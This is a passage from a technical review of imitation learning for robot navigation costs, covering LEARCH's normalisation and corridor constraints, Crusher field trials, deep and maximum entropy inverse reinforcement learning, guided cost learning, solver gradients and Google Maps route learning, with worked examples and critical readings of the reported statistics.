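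In this case, the plain update keeps lowering the cost of grass indefinitely. If we ignore the loss field, each round has ten grass examples labelled +1 and twelve labelled −1. Weighted least squares fits these with the value (10 − 12)/(10 + 12), or about −0.09. With a step size of 0.2, the cost of grass falls by 1.8 per cent per round, and after 100 rounds it is 16 per cent of its original value. The planner's path has not changed, so the next round makes the same correction.

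This does harm only when another demonstration also involves grass. If a second person drives round a meadow on a dirt track, the cost of grass has to be high enough to justify the detour, but the first demonstration keeps pushing it down. Ratliff and colleagues show a case like this, in which one overlong path prevents the planner from reproducing a reasonable one.

Their remedy is to scale the two sets of counts to the same size before subtracting them. Let $U_*$ be the planner's visitation counts and $U_e$ the expert's, with one entry for each distinct feature vector. The normalised direction is

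$$\frac{U_*}{\|U_*\|}-\frac{U_e}{\|U_e\|},$$

in place of the negative gradient $U_*-U_e$. Here the length $\|U\|$ is the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Ratliff and colleagues' Theorem 4.2 shows that this direction has a positive inner product with the negative gradient unless the two sets of counts are proportional. If $\theta$ is the angle between $U_*$ and $U_e$, multiplying out gives

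$$\Big\langle U_*-U_e,\;\frac{U_*}{\|U_*\|}-\frac{U_e}{\|U_e\|}\Big\rangle=\big(\|U_*\|+\|U_e\|\big)(1-\cos\theta),$$

which is zero only when $\theta$ is zero. When the paths cross quite different terrain, the normalised direction is close to the original one. When they cross the same terrain in the same proportions, it vanishes. On the grass, $U_*$ has the single entry 10 and $U_e$ the single entry 12. Both become 1, so they cancel and the cost of grass stays where it is.

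### Where the cancellation can fail

The cancellation depends on adding up identical cells first. Ratliff and colleagues' formula for fitting the regressor keeps every visit as a separate example and divides its weight by the square root of the sum of squared weights on its side, planner or expert. The ten planner visits then contribute 10/√10 and the twelve expert visits 12/√12, which leaves √10 − √12, or about −0.30. The L1 norm, the plain sum of the weights, avoids this problem, as the table shows.

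| Weighting | Each planner visit | Each expert visit | Net push on grass | Least-squares value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | −2 | −0.091 |
| L2, visit by visit | 0.316 | 0.289 | −0.30 | −0.046 |
| L1 | 0.100 | 0.083 | 0 | 0 |

L2 normalisation applied visit by visit halves the drift but doesn't stop it. Grouping identical cells would fix this in theory, but two real patches of grass seldom have exactly the same measurements, so L1 is the safer choice. Silver, Bagnell and Stentz (2008) used L1 in an earlier version of the method, described in *High Performance Outdoor Navigation from Overhead Data using Imitation Learning*. Ratliff and colleagues found that the two norms gave similar results in practice.

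The L1 version, however, has a weaker theoretical basis. In 2010, Silver and colleagues stated a theorem for it like the one for L2, but a small example contradicts the theorem. Suppose the expert crosses 12 cells of grass and one of dirt, while the planner crosses 10 of grass. In the order grass, dirt, the negative gradient is (−2, −1) and the L1 direction is (1/13, −1/13). Their inner product is −1/13, so a small step in the L1 direction makes the training objective worse. The L2 direction gives +0.08. One step of the proof assumes that the counts are proportional, but it needs to hold for any counts. This seems to do little harm, since the L1 direction lowers the cost of dirt relative to grass, and most people would draw the same conclusion from the demonstration.

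Silver and colleagues' printed algorithm has another pitfall. It subtracts the two counts for each feature vector before balancing them, so the identical grass cells would become a single example with a net count of −2, which balancing would not change. If all the feature vectors differ slightly, the subtraction doesn't combine any cells and the algorithm works as intended.

In both papers, the regression formulas also pool the visits from all demonstrations before scaling them. This corrects for demonstrations that are generally too long, but it does little about a single overlong path among good ones. If the other demonstrations contribute 1,000 visits on each side, the push on the overlong path's grass is 10/1010 − 12/1012, or about −2 parts in a thousand, which is nearly the same as without balancing. Scaling each demonstration separately would cancel this push.

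### Corridors around the expert path

People also make small errors in where they draw a path. A line drawn one cell too close to a wood puts the vehicle's footprint over the outermost trees, so LEARCH lowers the cost of trees. A corridor constraint allows for these errors by assuming that the best path lies within some distance $\beta$ of the demonstration. In each round, the program first runs the planner on the current cost map using only the cells inside this corridor. It then uses the resulting path in place of the expert path and compares it with the usual loss-augmented path.

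For one demonstration, with $N_e$ for the set of paths inside the corridor and $L(P)$ for the loss of a path, the objective becomes

$$R[c]=\min_{P\in N_e}C(P)-\min_P\big(C(P)-L(P)\big).$$

The first minimum is new, and it makes the objective non-convex. Suppose the corridor contains two routes of one cell each, with costs $a$ and $b$. The first term is 1 at $a=1$, $b=3$ and at $a=3$, $b=1$, but 2 halfway between. Training can therefore settle on whichever route was cheaper at the start. Ratliff and colleagues acknowledge that a single path can lead to a poor cost function in this way. No theorem rules this out for larger training sets, but they report that on their own data all the local minima were satisfactory once they used more than a few examples.

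In one of Silver and colleagues' illustrations, two demonstrated paths run slightly too close to some trees. Without a corridor, this keeps the cost of the trees too low for the planner to reproduce one of the paths. Adding a corridor lets the cost rise far enough, and the trees' average cost ends up three times as high.

A corridor can also shorten an overlong path if the shortcut lies inside it. It does not help when the person went left round a large obstacle and the right-hand side was slightly shorter, which is a case for normalisation. Ratliff and colleagues suggest corridors of varying width, narrow where the exact position matters and wide elsewhere, or several separate corridors when the expert considers two routes equally good. (Maximum entropy methods handle noisy experts with a probability model instead.)

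### The effect on held-out paths

Silver and colleagues first tested the balanced weighting on simulated demonstrations, which they made by running the planner on an arbitrary cost function. Balanced and plain weighting performed about equally well when LEARCH was trained on these paths. On paths that people had drawn over the same kind of overhead data, balanced weighting did significantly better. The simulated paths were all achievable because the planner had generated them, so the difference in results is good evidence that balancing helps by correcting for human inefficiency.

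Ratliff and colleagues found that normalisation lowered validation loss in tests with up to 40 training paths. They also tried corridors up to 15 cells wide. Narrow corridors worked better than none, but the benefit disappeared as the corridors widened, presumably because a wide corridor lets the planner ignore the expert's deliberate choices.

Silver and colleagues found the same pattern in data from Crusher's onboard sensors, but there the corridor's width changed the loss by at most 0.016, less than 3 per cent, since the vertical axis of their plot runs only from 0.588 to 0.604. They propose choosing the width by validation performance, but part of such a small gain could come from picking the best of several widths on the same held-out paths. The evidence for balancing is therefore stronger than the evidence for the corridor.

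### Learned and engineered overhead maps

Crusher belonged to a programme of DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. The vehicle had to drive safely and as quickly as possible through waypoints 0.2 to 2 kilometres apart (Bagnell, Bradley and colleagues, *Learning for Autonomous Navigation*, 2010). An overhead map let it plan around a wood or a ravine long before its own sensors could detect one.

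Engineers had already produced such maps using the method in *Experimental Analysis of Overhead Data Processing To Support Long Range Navigation* (Silver, Sofman and colleagues, 2006). A classifier labelled the terrain, and an engineer chose a cost for each class by hand. The researchers compared one of these maps with a learned one on held-out paths from a team member who had not worked directly on overhead costs. The average validation loss was 0.675 for the engineered map and 0.551 for the learned map.

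This loss is the average of $1-e^{-d^2/\sigma^2}$ over the cells of the planned path, where $d$ is the distance from each cell to the nearest cell of the expert path and $\sigma$ sets the scale. (Both papers print the formula without the minus sign in the exponent.) A loss of 0.551 is far from perfect agreement. A path would score about that if 55 per cent of its cells were very far from the expert path and the rest were exactly on it. The learned map's loss was 18 per cent lower than the engineered map's. Silver and colleagues give the reduction as 23 per cent, which is roughly the difference as a percentage of the learned map's loss.

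A second comparison, on a site of 2 square kilometres, also measured the expert's time. Labelling terrain for the classifier took 40 minutes and tuning the class costs another 20, while drawing example paths took 12. The validation loss was 0.56 for the engineered map and 0.43 for the learned one. When the researchers trained LEARCH on only the classifier's output, which reduced the terrain to five numbers per cell, the loss was 0.52. Better costs for the same classes therefore account for about 0.04 of the improvement, and the other 0.09 came from features that the classification had discarded, which an engineer could hardly use by hand when there are dozens of them.

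### Two field comparisons

Two further tests took place at different sites, several months apart. In each, Crusher drove the same course several times, and only the overhead map changed between runs. The researchers scored each run by adding up the costs that Crusher's onboard perception system assigned to the terrain it crossed.

| Course and map | Distance (km) | Average speed (m/s) | Total cost | Highest cost |
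|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, learned | 6.63 | 2.59 | 11,108 | 23.6 |
| 1, engineered | 6.49 | 2.38 | 14,385 | 264.5 |
| 2, learned | 6.01 | 2.32 | 17,942 | 100.2 |
| 2, engineered | 5.81 | 2.23 | 21,220 | 517.9 |
| 2, no map | 6.19 | 1.65 | 26,693 | 224.9 |

With the learned map, Crusher drove 2 to 3 per cent further than with the engineered map but incurred 23 per cent less cost on the first course and 15 per cent less on the second. It also drove faster on average, which suggests that the ground was easier. On the second course, the engineered map reduced the cost by 5,473 compared with driving without a map, and the learned map reduced it by another 3,278, so having a map at all made more difference than how the team made it.

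The gain in time was smaller. Dividing distance by average speed gives about 43 minutes with the learned map and 45 with the engineered map on the first course. The second course took about 43 minutes with either map, compared with about 63 without one. Since the programme wanted the fastest safe route, the case for the learned map on that course depends almost entirely on the safety of the terrain.

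Crusher made only five runs and drove each course only once with each map, so the variation between runs with the same map is unknown. Silver and colleagues treated each section between waypoints as an independent trial and found that the improvement in cost was significant at the 5 per cent level and the improvement in speed at the 10 per cent level. But consecutive sections of one drive are not independent, so the evidence is weaker than those levels suggest. The highest cost is even less reliable because it depends on a single reading.

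Another doubt concerns the scoring system, Crusher's onboard perception. It measured the ground at much higher resolution than any satellite image, and its engineers had refined it for years, so it was a reasonable standard for assessing the terrain. But its cost function was hand-tuned at the time, so any hazard it underrated would go unnoticed in every run. It could also favour a map that happened to agree with its designers' judgement. Such a bias would more likely have helped the engineered map than the learned one, so the learned map's advantage may be larger than the result shows.

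LEARCH also became the default way of making Crusher's overhead maps in 2007 and 2008. The vehicle drove more than 600 kilometres using them in sponsor-monitored tests, on courses up to 20 kilometres long. These tests show that the learned maps were dependable enough for routine use, but they do not measure the maps' advantage over engineered ones, because nobody drove the same 600 kilometres with engineered maps.

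### Learning from what the vehicle sees

An overhead map is complete before the vehicle sets off, but onboard sensors reveal the terrain only as it drives. Crusher's detailed perception reached 20 metres, and its coarser long-range perception reached 60. The measured features of a bush also change as the vehicle approaches it. *Perceptual Interpretation for Autonomous Navigation through Dynamic Imitation Learning* (Silver, Bagnell and Stentz, 2009) extended LEARCH to this incomplete, changing data.

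The extension splits one demonstrated drive into many moments. For each moment, the program reconstructs the features that the sensors had supplied by then and takes the rest of the drive as the expert path. The planner starts from the same position with the same features, and beyond sensor range it uses another source of costs, such as the overhead map. The regression includes only visits to cells within view, because the learned function does not set the costs of other cells. The costs of those other cells still affect the route, so the learner finds onboard costs that work with the particular overhead map in use.

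The path recorded after a given moment is an imperfect record of what the driver intended at that moment. Suppose a driver heads straight for a gap, discovers that it is a dead end, and turns back. The path recorded from the earlier moment includes the detour, although nothing in the sensor data explains it. To remove such moments, Silver and colleagues first train on each drive separately, using more complex regressors than they intend to use in the end. They then drop the moments where the cost of the expert path still exceeds that of the planner's path by an unusually large amount, since an example that even a very flexible cost function cannot explain is probably faulty.

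In a test on one drive, the filter removed about 10 per cent of the moments. Loss on the remaining 90 per cent fell, as expected, and loss on held-out drives also fell slightly. The filter could also discard a correct reaction to a rare hazard. Silver and colleagues argue that the learner could not have used such an example with its current features, and that an engineer can inspect the few discarded moments to see what the perception system lacks.

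Replanning within a corridor also helps when the driver knows more about the terrain than the robot does. The driver may know, for example, that a bridge lies beyond the next hill, while the robot's map doesn't show it. The program restricts the expert path to the corridor only where the sensors can see, and replans the rest with the robot's own information. This removes the disagreement about distant terrain without discarding the evidence about nearby terrain.

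### Which planner to train with

Crusher drove with two planners. Field D* supplied a route to the goal, and a local planner chose among a small set of motions that the vehicle could carry out, using Field D* to estimate the cost from the end of each motion. The planner used in training affects how high the cost of an obstacle has to be. If an unconstrained planner can avoid a bush by crossing 1 extra metre of grass, the learner only has to make the bush cost more than 1 metre of grass. But if the smallest motion that misses the bush adds 5 metres, the vehicle will drive straight through a bush that costs the same as 2 metres of grass.

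Training with the local planner adds noise to the costs, because the planner considers so few motions at a time that often none of them matches what the driver did. To address this, Silver and colleagues first learned costs with the global planner and used them to score each motion available to the local planner by its average cost plus a penalty for length. The motion with the best score then replaced the driver's path as the example. Their 2010 paper credits this step to *Applied Imitation Learning for Autonomous Navigation in Complex Natural Terrain* (Silver, Bagnell and Stentz, 2009).

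They compared three learned cost functions with the engineered one over more than 150 kilometres, with 295 waypoint-to-waypoint trials for each. An asterisk marks a difference from the engineered function that they report as statistically significant.

| Cost function | Commanded speed (m/s) | Changes of direction per metre | Motor current (A) | Safety stops per trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered | 3.24 | 0.107 | 7.53 | 0.027 |
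| Learned with global planner | 3.34* | 0.081* | 7.11* | 0.054* |
| Learned with local planner | 3.28 | 0.100 | 7.35 | 0.034 |
| Learned with local planner and replaced examples | 3.39* | 0.082* | 7.02* | 0.030 |

The cost function learned with the global planner made Crusher faster but too aggressive, and it needed twice as many emergency stops for safety. This supports the argument about the bush. Training with the local planner gave results close to those of the engineered function. Replacing the examples as well made the vehicle faster and smoother, with less backing up and less strain on the motors.

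Silver and colleagues describe this last version as seemingly as safe as the engineered one. The rates correspond to about 9 stops against 8. With so few events, a rough 95 per cent interval for the ratio runs from less than half to nearly three, so the trials cannot exclude a substantial difference in either direction. Even the doubling with the global planner amounts to 16 stops against 8. That difference is not significant in a simple two-sided comparison of the counts (p is about 0.15), although it was significant in the researchers' own test, which compared the systems waypoint by waypoint.

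Learning the cost function saved a lot of labour. Silver and colleagues estimated that the engineered cost function had taken hundreds of hours of work, with 145 changes to its structure and more than 300 recorded parameter changes in over three years. The training set for the learned functions was about 3 kilometres of driving, collected in a few hours. But the learned functions used perceptual features that engineers had developed over the same years, and the researchers still had to work out the balancing, the filtering and the treatment of the local planner. A few hours is a fair estimate for a team that already has the features and these methods.

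These cost functions describe preferences about terrain but not about motion, such as how far to drive to avoid a sharp turn. In 2010, Silver and colleagues thought this omission contributed to the local planner's trouble matching human drivers. Silver, Bagnell and Stentz (2012) extended the approach to motion preferences in *Learning Autonomous Driving Styles and Maneuvers from Expert Demonstration*. They report that, in simulation and on a real vehicle, it performed better than hand tuning and took less of the expert's time.

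## From boosted regressors to deep reward networks

LEARCH fits a new regressor in every round, but its training signal, the expert's visitation counts minus the planner's, can train other kinds of cost function too. Let $c_\theta$ be a neural network that maps a feature vector to a cost, and let $\theta$ stand for all its weights. For one demonstration, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta R=\sum_j(\mu_j-\mu_j^*)\,\nabla_\theta c_\theta(f_j).$$

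The first factor comes from the two paths, as in LEARCH. The second measures how the cost of cell $j$ changes with each weight. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for training networks, computes this sum by working backwards through the layers. The program doesn't need to differentiate the planner, because the subgradient depends on the planner only through the path it returns. After each planner run, the program slightly changes the weights of a single network instead of adding a regressor.

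### Expected counts in place of one path

Much of deep reward learning builds on maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008. It assumes that the expert picks a path at random but prefers cheap ones. A path $p$ with cost $C(p)$ has probability

$$P(p)=\frac{e^{-C(p)}}{\sum_{p'}e^{-C(p')}} .$$

Training makes the expert path $e$ as probable as possible, which means minimising

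$$C(e)+\log\sum_{p}e^{-C(p)} .$$

The derivative of this objective with respect to the cost of cell $j$ is $\mu_j-\mathbb E[\mu_j]$, where $\mathbb E[\mu_j]$ is the average number of visits to the cell over all paths, weighted by their probabilities. These expected counts replace the planner's counts.

| Method | Counts subtracted from the expert's | Change to the cost function |
|---|---|---|
| LEARCH | One loss-augmented path | Adds a regressor to the log-cost |
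| Deep LEARCH | One loss-augmented path | Adjusts the weights of one network |
| Linear maximum entropy | Expected counts | Adjusts one weight per feature |
| Deep maximum entropy | Expected counts | Adjusts the weights of one network |

The two objectives are closely related. If we divide every cost by a number $T$ and multiply the objective by $T$, we get $C(e)+T\log\sum_p e^{-C(p)/T}$. As $T$ approaches zero, the second term approaches minus the cost of the cheapest path, which gives the MMP objective without a loss field.

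On the road, shrub and rock map, using expected counts avoids the mistake LEARCH made in its first round, when it had only path A to learn from and wrongly lowered the cost of rock. With every cell at a cost of 1, the expert path costs 6 and each rival costs 4, so the expert path has a probability of 6 per cent and each rival 47 per cent. Every shrub and rock cell therefore receives an upward push of 0.47.

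Maximum entropy training also continues after LEARCH has stopped. In the additive example, the expert path has a final cost of 2.4, and its rivals have final costs of 4.8 and 3.2. The MMP objective is zero at these costs, but the expert path's probability is only 65 per cent, so maximum entropy training would keep widening the gaps.

Random choice also provides a sensible explanation for overlong demonstrations. In the earlier example, a person crossed 12 cells of grass where 10 would have been enough, and the plain LEARCH update lowered the cost of grass indefinitely. Suppose the map also has 20 routes of 14 cells. As the cost of grass falls, the longer routes become more probable and the expected length rises. It reaches 12 when the cost of grass is $\log(20)/4$, or about 0.75, and the updates then cancel.

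Computing expected counts takes more work than an A* search. A* can find a path without exploring most of the map, but expected counts require a sum over all paths. Dynamic programming makes this sum manageable by working backwards from the goal to find the probability of each move, then forwards from the start to find how often the random policy visits each cell.

### A weight step as a smoothed gradient

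LEARCH needs a regressor because the functional gradient consists of isolated spikes. A network seems to skip that step, but its weights do the same smoothing. Let $d_j=\mu_j^*-\mu_j$ be the push on cell $j$, positive where the cost should rise. After a small weight step of size $\eta$, the cost of any feature vector $x$ changes by approximately

$$\eta\sum_j d_j\,K(x,f_j),\qquad K(x,x')=\nabla_\theta c_\theta(x)^T\,\nabla_\theta c_\theta(x') .$$

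The function $K$, called the neural tangent kernel in deep learning, measures how strongly changing the cost at one feature vector affects the cost at another. It is large when both costs respond to the same weights. Each spike at $f_j$ thus becomes a smooth bump, $K(\cdot,f_j)$, which also changes the cost of terrain that neither path crossed.

Grubb and Bagnell (2010), in *Boosted Backpropagation Learning for Training Deep Modular Networks*, derive the spike and kernel updates together and attribute their difference to the function space. The gradient of $f(x)$ with respect to $f$ is the bump $K(x,\cdot)$ in a kernel's function space, but in the space boosting uses it is a spike, which then needs a projection.

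The table compares the first-round cost changes, leaving out the step size, on the road, shrub and rock map when the planner returns A. The linear row is for a cost function with a weight on brightness and a constant, for which $K(b,b')=1+bb'$. The next row uses a bell-shaped kernel with a width of 0.1.

| Direction of change | Shrub (0.2) | Road (0.5) | Rock (0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact spikes | 4.00 | −6.00 | 0 |
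| Linear cost, one weight step | −2.44 | −3.10 | −3.76 |
| Bell-shaped kernel | 3.93 | −5.96 | −0.07 |
| Two-leaf tree | 1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

The linear step lowers the cost of all terrain, and of rock most, although the gradient contains no rock. It still improves the objective, because the expert path's cost falls by 18.6 and A's by only 9.8. The narrow kernel almost reproduces the spikes, so it avoids the mistake about rock, but the learner would also learn little about road of a different brightness. Choosing a network architecture therefore involves the same compromise as choosing a regressor.

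However, a weight step and a regression weight evidence differently. Suppose identical grass accounts for 1,000 planner visits and 900 expert visits, and the planner also crosses two cells of rock. With a narrow kernel, a weight step raises grass by 100 and rock by 2. With separate leaves for grass and rock, weighted least squares gives 0.05 for grass and 1 for rock. The regression corrects a rare but clear mistake much faster, but with only two cells it is also more likely to be fitting noise.

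To first order, a small weight step lowers the objective by

$$\eta\sum_{j,k}d_j\,d_k\,K(f_j,f_k)=\eta\,\|\nabla_\theta R\|^2 .$$

This quantity is zero if the spikes cancel after smoothing, even when the two paths differ. A network can therefore get stuck where a better-chosen regressor would still make progress. Grubb and Bagnell call such points parametric local optima because they come from the choice of weights, not the structure of the system.

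### Boosting the layers of a network

Grubb and Bagnell wanted the benefits of both approaches. Their system had one module that turned satellite images into features, a second that turned features into costs, and an A* planner. Backpropagation carried the error back through the modules. Each learning module fitted a regressor to the errors it received instead of taking a gradient step on its weights.

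At the time, gradient descent on the weights was an unreliable way to train a deep chain of modules. Bradley's thesis *Learning In Modular Systems* (2009) reports that it had rarely worked in systems of more than three modules, apart from convolutional networks.

Grubb and Bagnell trained their system on four example paths, with a 5-by-5 patch of image data around each cell as input. They compared an ordinary two-layer network with a boosted one of the same structure, which used linear least-squares regressors, and tested both on ten paths across an unseen map. The ordinary network had driven all costs to zero, so the planner took straight lines, but the boosted network performed very well.

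They suggest that the ordinary network failed because the expert paths were longer than the planned ones, so more updates lowered costs than raised them. The kernel formula makes this plausible. If an untrained network treats all cells as nearly alike, $K$ is close to a constant $k$. An expert path of 120 cells and a planned path of 100 then change every cost on the map by about $-20k$, whatever the terrain.

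This result is striking, but it comes from a very small test. The regressors in the boosted version also rescaled the features by least squares, so boosting may not fully explain the result. Grubb and Bagnell describe the boosted version only as competitive with ordinary backpropagation on their other data sets.

Boosting each module separately made it easier to control overfitting. The program could choose each regressor's penalty strength by cross-validation on the errors its module received, without testing every combination of settings for the whole system. It chose weak penalties early in training and much stronger ones later.

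The experiment also shows why boosted trees fit poorly into deep systems. A lower module's error is the upper module's error multiplied by the upper module's derivative. A tree is constant within each leaf, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere and no error reaches the modules below. Grubb and Bagnell therefore allow trees only in the first learning module, which has nothing to train below it. A tree that maps features to costs can't help a network below it learn better features.

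### Deep maximum entropy

*Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner, 2015) trains a convolutional network that takes a whole map of features and returns a reward for every cell. In each round, the program computes the stochastic policy for these rewards and the expected number of visits to each cell under that policy. It then subtracts these counts from the expert's and backpropagates the difference through the network.

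They tested the method on Objectworld, the grid of coloured objects from Levine and colleagues' 2011 GPIRL paper. The reward is positive in cells that are both within three cells of one colour and within two of another, negative in cells near only the first, and zero elsewhere. They made 30 per cent of the expert's moves random so that the demonstrations would be imperfect. The network, which had two hidden layers, needed more demonstrations than GPIRL to perform about as well. Linear maximum entropy could not represent the reward. With additional irrelevant colours, the network overfitted slightly more than GPIRL.

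Their second test, Binaryworld, suits a network much better. Every cell is randomly red or blue, and its nine features are the colours of the cells in the 3-by-3 block centred on it. The reward is positive if exactly four of the nine are blue, negative if exactly five are, and zero otherwise. The network clearly outperformed GPIRL and a method that, like FIRL, builds features from logical conjunctions.

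Binaryworld also shows what a network can express more compactly than a tree. If $n$ is the number of blue cells and $[z]_+$ means $z$ when $z$ is positive and zero otherwise, then

$$r(n)=[n-3]_+-3\,[n-4]_++3\,[n-5]_+-[n-6]_+$$

is 1 for four blue cells, −1 for five and 0 for any other number. Each bracket is one hidden unit, so four units are enough. A single tree has to check all nine colours before it can tell that exactly four are blue. It needs a separate leaf for each of the 252 patterns with four or five blue cells, as well as leaves for the rest.

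Wulfmeier and colleagues also ran both tests without the designed features. The input recorded only which object or colour was in each cell, and a five-layer network learned to compute the relevant distances and neighbourhoods with its convolutional filters. This network needed more demonstrations, but as their number grew, its performance approached that of the network with designed features. LEARCH cannot learn such spatial features because its trees only combine the features of one cell, so an engineer has to decide in advance which measurements of the surroundings to include.

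These were small synthetic problems, and Wulfmeier and colleagues present most of the results as curves. They didn't test LEARCH or MMPBoost, so the evidence that their network is better than boosted costs on Objectworld is indirect. GPIRL beat LEARCH and MMPBoost in 2011, and the network matched GPIRL in 2015, but the two comparisons used different sets of demonstrations.

### Learning costs without a map planner

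A robot arm that pours from a cup has no grid on which to run A*, and nobody may have a good model of how the cup and its contents move. Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, estimate the expected term from motions that the robot actually carries out. For sampled motions $p_k$, the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta C_\theta(e)-\sum_k\frac{w_k}{\sum_m w_m}\nabla_\theta C_\theta(p_k),\qquad w_k=\frac{e^{-C_\theta(p_k)}}{q(p_k)},$$

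averaged over the demonstrations, where $q(p_k)$ is the probability density with which the robot's controller produced the motion. Dividing by $q$ corrects for motions that the controller produces unusually often. If two equally likely samples cost 4 and 10, the cheaper one gets 99.8 per cent of the weight, so the update is almost the same as a comparison with one planned path.

The method alternates between improving the controller under the current costs and using its new motions to improve the costs. Like LEARCH's planner, the controller keeps finding motions whose costs are too low. Samples from a fixed controller would soon stop revealing such mistakes. In simulation, earlier sampling methods generally did not improve with more samples, because all their samples came from the same distribution.

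People guided the arm of a real PR2 robot through 25 to 30 demonstrations of each of two tasks, placing a plate in a dish rack and pouring almonds into a cup. Guided cost learning succeeded in every trial with the plate, while relative entropy inverse reinforcement learning, an earlier sampling method, never did. For pouring, guided cost learning succeeded in 84.7 per cent of trials, compared with 10 per cent for the earlier method. When Finn and colleagues removed the hidden layers from the cost function, neither method ever poured successfully, which is good evidence that this task needed a nonlinear cost.

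The learned cost did not transfer as well as the behaviour. When Finn and colleagues kept the pouring cost and trained a new controller on it from scratch, success fell to 34 per cent. They explain that the costs for complex skills described the demonstrations only locally, but they could still use the controller the robot had learned alongside each cost. LEARCH, by contrast, keeps only the cost function, which has to work with a new plan on every map.

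Like LEARCH's regressors, a flexible network needed limits on overfitting. One penalty discouraged sudden changes in cost along a motion, and another encouraged costs to fall steadily during a demonstration. The network took as input image features from a separately trained network, as well as positions and velocities. An attempt to learn costs directly from pixels failed because too many cost functions were consistent with the demonstrations.

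### Gradients through a planner

Another approach puts the planner inside a network and asks how the final error would change if the planner's input costs changed. Usually it would not change at all, as with the path loss in MMP. Vlastelica, Paulus and colleagues (2019), in *Differentiation of Blackbox Combinatorial Solvers*, replace this useless zero gradient with one that takes a second planner run. The planner first turns the costs $w$ into a path $y$. If $L$ is the error and $\lambda$ is a positive setting, the program then plans again with the costs

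$$w'=w+\lambda\,\frac{dL}{dy}$$

to get a path $y_\lambda$, and returns $(y_\lambda-y)/\lambda$ as the gradient. A step against it raises costs on the first path and lowers them on the second.

If the error counts the cells on which the planner and the expert disagree, $dL/dy$ is −1 on the expert path and +1 elsewhere, so the second run lowers the cost of the expert's cells and raises the cost of all others. LEARCH changes the costs in the opposite direction by subtracting the loss, which draws the planner away from the expert path. It then compares this deliberately bad path with the expert's, while the solver gradient compares the planner's ordinary path with the deliberately improved one from the second run.

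If $\lambda$ is large enough, the improved path is the expert path. On the road, shrub and rock map with all costs at 1, this happens when $6(1-\lambda)<4(1+\lambda)$, so $\lambda$ must exceed 0.2. The gradient is then the expert's counts minus the planner's, all multiplied by $1/\lambda$, which is the MMP update without the loss field. With $\lambda=0.1$, the second run returns A again, so the gradient is zero. Vlastelica and colleagues therefore recommend fairly large values of $\lambda$, and used about 10 to 20 in their experiments.

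They trained a convolutional network on 10,000 images of maps from the game Warcraft II, each paired with its lowest-cost route between opposite corners. The network produced a cost for every tile, and Dijkstra's algorithm turned these costs into a path. The table shows how often the path on a new map had the lowest possible cost. The comparison network, ResNet18, predicted the path without a planner.

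| Map size in tiles | With Dijkstra | ResNet18 alone |
|---|---|---|
| 12 by 12 | 96.0% | 23.0% |
| 18 by 18 | 94.4% | 0.7% |
| 24 by 24 | 94.4% | 0.0% |
| 30 by 30 | 94.0% | 0.0% |

ResNet18 reached at least 95 per cent on the training maps at every size, so its problem was generalisation. This result strongly supports keeping the planner, but the experiment did not include margin training, so it doesn't show that solver gradients are better. The demonstrations were exactly optimal, so they lacked the small detours that caused trouble for LEARCH.

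When expert paths are available, MMP already provides a gradient and needs only one planner run. Solver gradients are more useful when the error comes from something that happens after planning. They also work with planners for other problems. For example, *Neuro-algorithmic Policies enable Fast Combinatorial Generalization* (2021) uses them with a shortest-path planner whose costs change over time.

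### Route learning in Google Maps

The largest comparison that includes margin methods is in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes et al., 2023), which uses routes that people drove with Google Maps. The road network has 200 million states, and the dataset has 110 million training routes and 10 million validation routes. The features of a road segment include its predicted travel time, length, surface, speed limit and road type. The main comparison covers nine cities and regions, with 360,000 validation routes.

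Their tests include linear LEARCH and Deep LEARCH, which they credit to Mainprice and colleagues (2016). Both use ordinary gradient steps, so the results don't show how well boosted trees would perform. They also tested their own method, receding horizon inverse planning (RHIP), which follows a random policy for a set number of steps and then the lowest-cost path to the goal. With no random steps it reduces to MMP, and with an unlimited number it becomes the maximum entropy method.

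The table shows the percentage of validation routes that each method reproduced exactly. The network had two hidden layers of 18 units. "Individual costs" means one adjustable value for every road segment.

| Vehicle and cost function | LEARCH | Maximum entropy | RHIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, linear | 42.4 | 45.2 | 45.5 |
| Car, network | 42.4 | 45.4 | 46.3 |
| Car, individual costs | 48.5 | 49.2 | 49.3 |
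| Car, network and individual costs | 46.8 | 50.1 | 50.3 |
| Two-wheeler, linear | 46.9 | 49.1 | 49.4 |
| Two-wheeler, network | 47.8 | 49.6 | 50.0 |
| Two-wheeler, individual costs | 52.3 | 54.0 | 54.1 |
| Two-wheeler, network and individual costs | 52.2 | 54.9 | 55.6 |

LEARCH came last in every row. For cars, its linear and network versions both did slightly worse than the hand-tuned costs that training started from, which reproduced 42.7 per cent of the routes. With so many validation routes, sampling error can't explain gaps of two or three points between LEARCH and maximum entropy.

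Disagreement between drivers is a likely reason. Suppose 51 per cent of drivers take one of two routes and 49 per cent take the other. The margin objective is minimised when the more popular route's cost is lower by the full margin, and the same would be true if 90 per cent had chosen it. Maximum entropy makes the popular route's cost lower by $\log(0.51/0.49)$, or 0.04, so a weak preference has little effect on the shared costs. Barnes and colleagues also say that MMP is not robust to real-world noise.

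A fixed bias in the margin method may have added to the gap. Barnes and colleagues tried margins of 0.1 to 0.3 and added a bias slightly larger than the margin to each segment's cost, apparently to keep costs positive during training. This also favors routes with fewer segments. LEARCH's balanced weighting and exponentiated update might have helped too, but the researchers report no test of either.

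The hard minimum avoids a problem with the maximum entropy sum over paths, which can become infinite if costs are too low because the number of long paths then grows faster than their weights shrink. Barnes and colleagues proved exactly when this happens and saw large jumps in the training loss near the limit. On a large grid with eight possible moves and a uniform cost $c$, the total weight of all $n$-step paths is roughly $(8e^{-c})^n$, so the sum is finite only if $c$ is above about 2.08. LEARCH's usual starting cost of 1 would be too low. MMP doesn't have this problem, and neither does RHIP with a limited number of random steps.

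RHIP was most accurate with ten random steps and trained 70 per cent faster than maximum entropy. It was only about 0.2 percentage points more accurate than the next-best method, with p-values of 0.051 for cars and 0.122 for two-wheelers, so the faster training is the more convincing result.

The choice of cost function made a bigger difference than the training method. Replacing the linear function with a network gained less than one percentage point under every method, while giving each road segment its own cost gained four to six points. These individual costs can correct errors in the map. In Nottingham, for example, the map had marked a good route as private property because of a gate that never closes. But the costs learned for one map's segments can't be applied to a new map.

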